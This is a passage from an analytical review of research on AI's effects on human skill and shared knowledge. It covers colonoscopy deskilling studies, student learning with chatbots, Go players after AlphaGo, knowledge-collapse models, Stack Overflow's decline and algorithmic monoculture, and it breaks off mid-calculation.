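In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months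 after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age can't explain much of the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by

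6.0 ÷ (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 29 percentage points

to produce the whole difference, far more than a three-year shift in the median suggests. A statistical adjustment for age and sex also left the result almost unchanged.

Changes that nobody measured are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. A change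 in the kind of patient seems a more serious problem, especially because the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results over three months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall drop, because the centres were not chosen for having high initial rates.

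In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be chance. The doctors may have become less skilled and the AI failed to make up for the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 when compared with those before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials of such tools use the first comparison, and so may overstate the benefit if using AI makes doctors worse at the unaided examinations in the control group.

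Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought a change of habit more likely. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who expect the AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the examination. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which fits this account, but the study has no data on how long or how carefully the doctors looked. Under either explanation, a patient examined without AI is worse off if small growths go unnoticed, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost ability. Replying to the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

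### Later studies found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
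|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI made no clear difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial counted only larger polyps, so it would have missed a decline in attention to tiny ones.

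Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, suggest a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided rate fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to have AI again soon may look less carefully without it, and may recover once it is gone for good. The effect would then be temporary, but hospitals that adopt AI usually intend to keep it, so their doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system failed.

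A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is harder to fit into this account. It followed one centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so doctors moved between working with it and without it, as they did in Poland. Their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

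Detection rates may also miss part of what a good doctor does. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancers more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. They suggested that AI might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. Okumura answered in his *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large to need an AI's help, so unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. He also thought that studies of deskilling differed too much in their methods to support a firm conclusion.

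So far the evidence for lasting deskilling among doctors is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. That study is still a reasonable warning that doctors' performance without AI can fall while they are getting used to having it.

### Students who learn less in the first place

An experienced doctor can fall back on decades of practice, but a student who lets AI do the work may not have learned the skill yet. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year.

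The researchers could not see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen are much harder to give to a chatbot. If students were using AI to avoid work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

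The time college students took on word problems fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower on word problems, so the fall did not continue an existing trend.

Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students had simply become more efficient at word problems, using 12.2 million response times from a college placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems without supervision but did not change under supervision, so students had apparently become faster only where they could get help.

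The more important result comes from placement test questions that check whether students have retained earlier material. The platform assigns a few of these at random. In 6,698 supervised answers to them, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have got 60% right, that means about 53%. The interval is wide, from about 46% to just under 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would therefore have concluded that its applicants were getting better at mathematics.

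Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only an explanation involving AI predicts opposite results in the two settings. But two causes together could also produce them. Weaker reading, perhaps from school closures during the pandemic, could have lowered scores on supervised word problems while AI raised the scores of unsupervised students. The supervised results also come from different students from those whose study time fell, so the study can't show that the students who hurried also forgot the material. Four of the study's five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. The evidence that students used AI to finish faster is strong. The claim that this made them learn less is plausible but needs support from experiments.

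Surveys can add little to the evidence on how people perform once the AI is taken away. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students about their habits. Those who trusted and routinely used AI reported less reflection and critical thinking, but students who dislike reflection may be more likely to turn to AI.

### Hints instead of answers

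In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to one of three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only their books and notes. A second had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer whatever they asked. A third had the same model, instructed to guide students with hints without giving the answer. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

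| Condition | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than if they had never had it, yet they did not think they had learned less. This suggests that people may not notice their own decline in time to correct it. The hints prevented the harm, but the large advantage they gave during practice had disappeared by the exam.

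The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in the form of help. The ordinary one gave the right answer only about half the time, while the tutoring version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from teachers. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers rather than from being given answers at all. But students who were working through the problems should have caught many of the errors, and their practice scores were lower when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that they were copying.

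AI can improve learning. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. The order was random. The tutor guided students through each problem step by step. On tests immediately afterwards, the typical gain was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class. Students also worked at their own pace with the tutor, which may explain part of the advantage, and the experiment did not test what they remembered months later.

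Other randomised experiments confirm that the loss can appear quickly. Rismanchian and colleagues describe three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved people's mathematics and reading while they had it, but left them less persistent and less accurate on tasks without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let a random half use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

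Shen and Tamkin also watched how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all their code did badly on the quiz, while those who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves did about as well as people without AI. These groups were small, and people chose how to work, so those who asked questions may have been more curious programmers who would have learned more with any tool. But everyone had the same assistant, so no one could have predicted from the software alone who would learn.

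### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go are the clearest case of experts improving after a machine surpassed them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

Professional Go players' decisions had changed little in quality for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision. After AlphaGo, players also made more moves that nobody had recorded in the same position before, and these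 were better than earlier new moves.

Go players don't normally have AI help during tournaments, so these games measure what they can do unaided. But an AI grades the moves, which favours players who imitate AI, and a player could raise his score by memorising its openings. Memorisation seems to explain only part of the improvement. In *After AI beat them, professional go players got better and more creative* (2023), the essayist Henrik Karlsson reports that moves players could have memorised account for about 40% of it, and moves that differ from the AI's choice account for the rest.

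In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 moves from the years around the public release of a strong Go program that players could train with. Players made fewer and smaller errors after the release, and young players improved most. AlphaGo's victory alone may not have taught players much, but with such a program they can check their own decisions after a game by finding the move that lost it, trying an alternative and seeing how the evaluation changes.

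Like the Polish study, this research compares periods before and after an AI arrived, and other things changed too. But its baseline is decades of stable play, compared with three months in the Polish study. Go also suits learning unusually well because the players are highly motivated, the rules never change, and the program can evaluate any position within seconds. An officer who rules on disability claims has no such program, because nobody can calculate the true answer.

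### Does the form of help predict the outcome?

All of these systems count as decision support, so the label can't explain why some left people worse off and others did not.

| Study | What the AI provided | Unaided performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Answers on request | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Unchanged |
| Kestin and colleagues | Guidance one step at a time | Better than after a class |
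| Choi and colleagues | Criticism of moves already played | Better |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Marks on possible growths during the search | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same | No clear change |
| Okumura and colleagues | The same | No decline |

The form of help better explains when people lose skill. In education, answers harmed students' learning but hints did not, and in Go, criticism from the AI was associated with improvement. The colonoscopy AI gives something closer to an answer than a hint, because it points to the growth the doctor is meant to find, yet only one of the three studies found a loss of skill. Perhaps experts can keep an established skill while receiving answers that would stop a beginner from learning.

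A more precise explanation may be that people keep or gain a skill when they attempt the difficult step themselves before the AI does it. Hints usually require this attempt, while answers let people skip it, but an answer that comes after a serious attempt could work like a hint. Choudhuri and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which software students benefited from AI when they had first worked on a problem alone and ran into trouble when they turned to it too soon. This would also explain why Go players learn from a program that shows them the best move outright, because they see it after committing to their own.

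The explanation is still a guess that fits a handful of results from studies with different subjects, tasks and measures. A good test would give people the same correct information as an answer, a hint or a critique, vary whether it came before or after their own attempt, and then remove the AI for some months. If the guess is right, officers in a disability office would keep more of their skill with an AI that reviews their draft rulings than with one that recommends a ruling at the start. The office would save less time than it hoped, because officers would still have to write the drafts.

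Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular practice with the AI switched off as another safeguard, and recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI. Aviation offers some support. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. But manual flying is a skill of hand and eye, and the researchers did not assign practice at random.

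If the AI makes officers more accurate, having them practise without it on real claims leads to more wrong rulings. For example, if officers are right on 85% of claims with AI and 75% without it, and they decide one claim in ten unaided, the office's overall accuracy falls to 84%. Over 2.2 million claims a year, that is 22,000 more wrong rulings. Practising on old claims whose outcome is already known would take officers' time, but no claimant would lose benefits because of it. It would also show the office how well its staff can still judge alone.

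## Effects on shared knowledge and on the variety of opinion

An officer who spends an afternoon on a puzzling disability claim learns whether the claimant can work, and may also learn something about the illness that helps with other claims. If she tells her colleagues or adds a note to the office's guidance, the whole office knows a little more. An AI that gives her the answer saves her the afternoon, but then nobody writes the note. Tests of her skill would not measure this loss, because it falls on her colleagues.

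In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this process mathematically. They conclude that very accurate AI advice can gradually reduce a community's shared knowledge, and under some conditions eliminate it, even if everyone uses the advice sensibly.

### How good advice can drain a shared stock

In the model, each person's task requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how spinal injuries limit what people can do, is useful to everyone in the community. Context-specific knowledge, such as the state of a particular claimant's spine, concerns one case. The two are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Each person makes one prediction about the general question and one about her own case, and a prediction succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth.

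The process has four steps:

1. A person chooses how much effort to put into learning. Effort e costs e^α ÷ α, where the exponent α is greater than 1 and sets how steeply the cost rises.
2. Her effort produces a private signal about her own case and a small public signal about the general question. The community pools the public signals. Her own contribution is a tiny part of the pool, so she has no reason to work harder for its sake.
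3. The AI gives her another signal about her own case. This does the same job as her private signal, so further effort is worth less to her and she makes less of it.
4. The community receives fewer public signals. Meanwhile the world changes, and some of what it already knew goes out of date.

The model measures knowledge by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining error. A person's precision on her own case is

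Y = prior precision + private-learning rate × e + AI precision.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the community's precision on the general question. A prediction with precision τ succeeds with probability

G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a person gains 1 when both predictions succeed and nothing otherwise, she chooses the effort that maximises

G(X) × G(Y) − e^α ÷ α.

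The stock then changes according to

next X = 1 ÷ [drift variance + 1 ÷ (X + K × e)],

where the drift variance measures how fast the world changes, and K is the public-learning rate multiplied by the size of the community.

Some illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of any real office, show how this works. Let α be 2, the prior precision and the private-learning rate both 1, the stock 4, the drift variance 0.1 and K 20. Without AI, the best effort is about 0.19, and people are right about their own case 73% of the time. An AI with a precision of 3 cuts effort to about 0.025 and raises that success rate to 96%. The next period's stock is

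without AI: 1 ÷ [0.1 + 1 ÷ (4 + 20 × 0.192)] ≈ 4.4,

with AI: 1 ÷ [0.1 + 1 ÷ (4 + 20 × 0.025)] ≈ 3.1.

The first people to get the AI benefit because they inherit the old stock of shared knowledge and also receive the AI's advice. Later people inherit less. With the same numbers, the stock eventually settles at a level that depends on how good the AI is.

| AI precision | Long-run stock | Right on the general question | Right on own case | Right on both |
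|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 4.6 | 97% | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 83% | 96% | 79% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 68% | 99% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 45% | 99.7% | 45% |

People do best with an AI whose precision is about 2. At 3, they are still better off than without AI, although the stock of shared knowledge has more than halved. At 5, they are slightly worse off than without AI. At 8, the AI's advice on individual cases is almost perfect, but most decisions fail because people get the general question wrong.

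People in this model combine the AI's advice correctly with their own evidence and make both predictions themselves. The harm therefore comes from decision support, and it occurs without any of the over-reliance that experiments have found. Decision support can increase or reduce the stock of shared knowledge, depending on the kind of knowledge the AI supplies. A tool that finds and pools research on back injuries makes an officer's own effort more worthwhile, while one that tells her about the claimant's back makes it less so. In the model, tools of the first kind always leave people better off.

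The model also assumes that knowledge of one's own case is useless without general knowledge. That is reasonable for an officer who has to interpret the advice, but a patient who takes the right tablet recovers whether or not she understands medicine. If AI advice is complete enough to act on, people lose less when general knowledge shrinks. They would still need some general knowledge to notice that the advice had gone wrong. The model leaves out this danger because it holds the AI's quality constant.

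### When the stock falls to nothing

In the worked example the stock shrinks but never reaches zero. A complete collapse requires people to cut their effort very sharply when its reward falls. The model measures this response by the elasticity of effort,

ε = 1 ÷ (α − 1),

and collapse is possible only if ε is greater than 4. At exactly 4, halving the reward for effort would cut effort to a sixteenth. In the worked example ε is 1, so halving the reward only halves the effort.

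The threshold of 4 for ε comes from the case where the stock of knowledge, X, is very small. Change in the world then destroys an amount of knowledge proportional to X² in each period. The reward for effort is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the loss as X shrinks, and the stock declines to zero, whereas if ε is below 4, even a very small stock recovers.

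When ε is above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's precision. Below a critical level of precision, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, while one that starts with too little eventually loses it all. Above that level, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge. A small improvement in AI near the critical level can therefore wipe out knowledge that would otherwise have lasted. The critical level is higher for larger communities, but it rises only with the logarithm of their size.

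No one has measured ε. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's most important gap. They expect ε to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability keep them learning, and higher where people learn only to get a task done. They suggest studying firms that introduce AI assistants at different times and measuring how much staff contribute to shared repositories. They acknowledge that this would show how contributions respond to AI, which is not quite the same as ε. Staff might also start to share their explanations where the researchers can't see them.

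Kallel and El Louadi also expect the AI's advice to get worse as shared knowledge declines, and they treat this as a test of the theory. The prediction is sensible for systems that learn from human writing, but it is not part of the formal model. In that model, people lose general knowledge while the AI's advice stays just as good, so continued good advice would not refute the model.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that where collective knowledge could collapse, a regulator should first suspend AI advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy at the best level. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises this conclusion for a general audience. Kallel and El Louadi object that no developer gains by making its product worse, and that a worldwide cap would be extremely hard to enforce. They prefer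 better pooling of human knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues' model also supports. For example, a disability office could leave its AI unchanged and give officers paid time to write up unusual claims.

### Could something else refill the stock?

In the basic model, only human effort creates general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point out that this is no longer true, and cite AlphaFold, the AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to every biologist. AI might also let people create more general knowledge with the same effort, for instance by helping a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use.

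Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that adds its own discoveries in each period, which keeps the stock of shared knowledge from ever falling to zero. More accurate advice on individual cases still lowers the stock. In the worked example, people without AI eventually contribute about 3.9 units of precision per period. If people use an AI with a precision of 3, AI discoveries would have to add about 3.4 units per period, or 87% of what people used to contribute, to restore the stock to its old level.

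AI seems to be adding new knowledge in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI also helps to correct existing knowledge. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reported that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, and had found errors in the published arguments.

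These results fit the exception made by Acemoglu and colleagues, who expected AI to create real knowledge where a machine can check the answer, as in games, algorithm design and formal proof. A computer can check a proof in hours, but it can't determine whether a claimant with chronic pain could hold a job. The risk of collapse therefore looks much lower in mathematics than in fields where the truth emerges slowly or never.

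Human experts could also keep the stock from running out. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for assuming that everyone is the same kind of learner and produces general knowledge only as a by-product. Some senior people mainly maintain knowledge, for example by writing textbooks, training newcomers and correcting mistakes. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies pass on what they know after raising their own children. AI advice on individual cases doesn't remove these experts' reason to work. In the example, experts who reliably contributed one unit per period, about a quarter of what everyone used to contribute, would raise the long-run stock from 1.9 to about 3.2.

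This argument is strong for the present generation of experts. But if trainees who rely on AI never become experts, there could be fewer experts a few decades after AI arrives. The model can't represent this decline because it assumes that all generations are identical.

People might also spend the time AI saves them on harder problems that add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say that if this happened systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. They cite studies in which AI made customer-support agents and professional writers faster, but those studies did not measure what these workers added to other people's knowledge. An officer who saves an afternoon will probably spend it deciding another claim.

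### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions. It is the most cited real example of the process in the model, because a programmer who asks there to fix her own program leaves an answer that anyone can find later. Users posted about 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 109,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In September 2026 they posted 969 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

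Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's part in the decline. They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian version and a similar Chinese site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and with two mathematics forums, because it was still poor at advanced mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Experts cut their posting about as much as beginners, and readers' votes gave no sign that only the worse posts had disappeared. These findings are some evidence against Robbins's argument, at least for experts who volunteer.

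There are other explanations for Stack Overflow's decline. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Many users also found the site unfriendly. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that answer practical questions, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Their results rule out a fall in help-seeking of more than 3.4% in the first six months after ChatGPT's release. They repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and often found changes as large as those in published studies. Trends in online communities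 diverge even without AI, and a researcher can easily mistake this for an effect of AI.

Drift could account for some of the 25% fall on Stack Overflow, but not for the collapse that followed. If the site had kept shrinking at its 2016–2022 rate, it would still have received more than 70,000 questions in September 2026. Hostile moderation can't explain the collapse alone either, since users put up with it for years and still asked 1.3 million questions in 2022. The collapse probably came from hostile moderation combined with a new alternative, which gave people who disliked the site somewhere else to go. Reddit may have held up better because many people who ask about a lease or a diagnosis also want to hear from someone with the same experience.

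A fall in the number of questions does not mean an equal fall in knowledge, because a beginner who asks how to reverse a list adds nothing if the site already has the answer. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to grade questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that easy, common knowledge erodes first and complex knowledge persists.

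But these are shares of a shrinking total. The whole site received about 96% fewer questions at the end of that period than at the start. If Python questions declined at the same rate, the number of advanced ones fell by more than 80% even though their share more than tripled. Some of those advanced questions must have been about new problems that no existing answer covered.

Stack Overflow disagrees that knowledge has been lost. An executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) said that people now reach it in a different way. That is true of old answers, which AI models learned from and can repeat, but it is less convincing for new ones. A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot leaves the solution in a private conversation, where the AI company may be able to use it but other programmers can't search for or correct it. So the Stack Overflow data are good evidence that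 programmers share much less in public, but we can infer little from them about how much programmers know.

### An AI as reliable as finding out is costly

AI models learn largely from what people write, so their quality depends on whether people keep finding things out. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) analyses this dependence using an idea from the study of cultural evolution. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying others can spread through a population without making anyone better off. Copying takes less effort than learning first-hand, but copied knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. People therefore copy more until copying is no better than learning first-hand, a result now known as Rogers' paradox.

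In Le's version, people either find out a fact for themselves or ask an AI at almost no cost. Suppose the right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3. Someone who finds out gains 0.7, and someone who asks gains, on average, the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right more than 70% of the time, more people ask it. They repeat its answers in what they write, outdated facts pile up in the next model's training data, and its accuracy falls. If it drops below 70%, people go back to finding out. In the long run,

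AI accuracy = 1 − cost of finding out = 70%,

and people are no better off than before they had the AI.

Somebody must keep finding out to hold the accuracy at that level. If a share u of facts changes between one AI model and the next, and the cost of finding out is c, the share of training text that must come from people who did their own research is

u × (1 − c) ÷ [c × (1 − u)].

This is about 12% when u is 5% and c is 0.3. If AI writes part of the training text directly, a larger share of people must do their own research.

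The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of finding out the answer. When Le spreads these costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, the AI's accuracy settles at 81% and the average person gains 0.84 rather than 0.70. The people who benefit are those with high costs, who may include most people with a medical or legal question.

People can also escape the paradox by checking the AI's answers. Suppose users can test an answer against the world, at a loss of 0.05, and do their own research when it fails. Average gains then rise to about 0.93, and this outcome is stable. An earlier paper, *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025), also uses simulations to explore how people's strategies for learning from AI affect what a society knows.

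Here, unlike in the knowledge-collapse model, it matters a great deal whether a person forms a judgment. Someone who checks the AI's answer keeps its errors out of what the next AI learns, instead of passing them on by repeating the answer. With these values, checking is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is below 0.21. A disability officer can easily check a claim that the AI links to the exact page of a medical file, but not one for which it cites the whole 1,000-page file.

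Le has not tested these results on real users. The part about AI models has some experimental support, though only from small models. Le trained successive versions of a language model on facts about 2,000 fictional people who moved between cities. The training text was 30% new and 70% from the previous version. When 40% of the facts changed between versions, models that built on their predecessor gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on new text. A current AI that searches the web can avoid some of these errors, and one that runs an experiment is finding something out itself. Le's model leaves out such AIs, so it probably overstates how much of the work people must do.

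### One system for everyone, or many

AI also changes whose knowledge counts. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), studies this with a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with one independent piece of evidence and repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of the opinions around them. An AI also averages everyone's opinions and feeds that average back to them. Eventually everyone agrees, and the shared opinion is most accurate if each person's original evidence has had equal influence.

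Suppose a population has two groups, the larger making up two-thirds of it, and any two members of the same group are five times as likely to talk as two people from different groups. Without AI, the majority's evidence ends up with 76% of the influence rather than 67%, because its members mostly hear each other. Now suppose everyone gives half their attention to an AI that updates fully in every round. If its training data represent both groups in proportion to their size, the majority's influence falls to 70%, closer to its share of the population. If 90% of the data come from the majority, perhaps because its members write more online, its influence rises to 85%.

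The outcome therefore depends on the training data, and developers rarely know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any fixed weighting of the data would improve matters across a range of these conditions. They prove that a range of weightings would if the AI updates slowly, but essentially none would if it updates quickly. A fast AI keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced, which amplifies any existing distortion. A weighting fails this test if it does harm under any of the conditions, so a fast AI can still help in many of them, as the example shows.

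In the model, if each AI covers one topic, learns from the people who know about it and has most influence among them, knowledge of every topic improves compared with having no AI. Replacing these local systems with a single global one worsens knowledge of at least one topic. Much of the local systems' advantage comes from the assumption that each one learns from the right people. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that one very capable AI can replace many specialised sources without loss.

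### Better ideas that resemble each other

Researchers have measured variety directly in creative work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some could get story ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories also resembled each other more than the stories people wrote alone. Every writer had a reason to use the AI, even though the collection became less varied.

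AI's effect on the variety of writing depends on the model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Only the version trained on feedback made different people's essays more alike. The similarity came mainly from the text the AI contributed, while the words people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests that an AI that criticises a draft would reduce variety less than one that supplies sentences, though the experiment did not test this.

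Developers can also reduce variety before anyone uses a model. In one of Le's experiments, each new model learned from its predecessor's output. When Le kept only the half of each batch that the model rated most likely, the training text retained 5% of its original rare words after ten rounds, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Selecting text for being typical removes unusual material, whether or not that material is true.

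A loss of variety does society little harm when people are writing short stories, but it does more when they are looking for the cause of a disease or the flaw in a policy, because a group that starts from similar ideas may never consider the right one. These experiments did not measure that harm, and their participants produced a single piece of work rather than searching for months with the chance to compare results and change direction.

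### Many deciders, one set of errors

Algorithmic monoculture means that many people or organisations base their decisions on the same system, or on systems with the same flaws. It can do harm even if the system is more accurate than the people it advises, as in the example of the 101 voters who copied one advisor.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one in ten good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system, they all reject the same tenth of good applicants, who then can't get a job at any of the ten. Each employer has a 10% error rate in both cases, so a regulator who inspected them one at a time would see no difference.

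Relying on a single AI also weakens appeals. Suppose a disability officer and an appeal judge each wrongly deny 20% of sound claims. If their errors are independent, only 4% of claimants with sound claims lose twice. If both follow the same AI, with the same error rate, 20% lose twice because the judge repeats all of the officer's errors.

Organisations can all come to rely on the same algorithm even when each chooses sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses firms that hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. A firm that ranks the applicants itself may notice someone good whom the others overlooked. If every firm uses the same algorithm, later firms can only take the next name on the same list. Each firm may prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate than its own staff, yet together they may hire worse people than if none of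 them had used it.

Buying AI models from different companies only partly prevents them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

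Decision support limits monoculture to the extent that people keep using their own judgment. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells gave an AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own a weight of 0.55. Suppose that their own errors and the AI's are all independent and typically the same size. The correlation between the errors of any two advised pathologists is then

0.44² ÷ (0.44² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.39,

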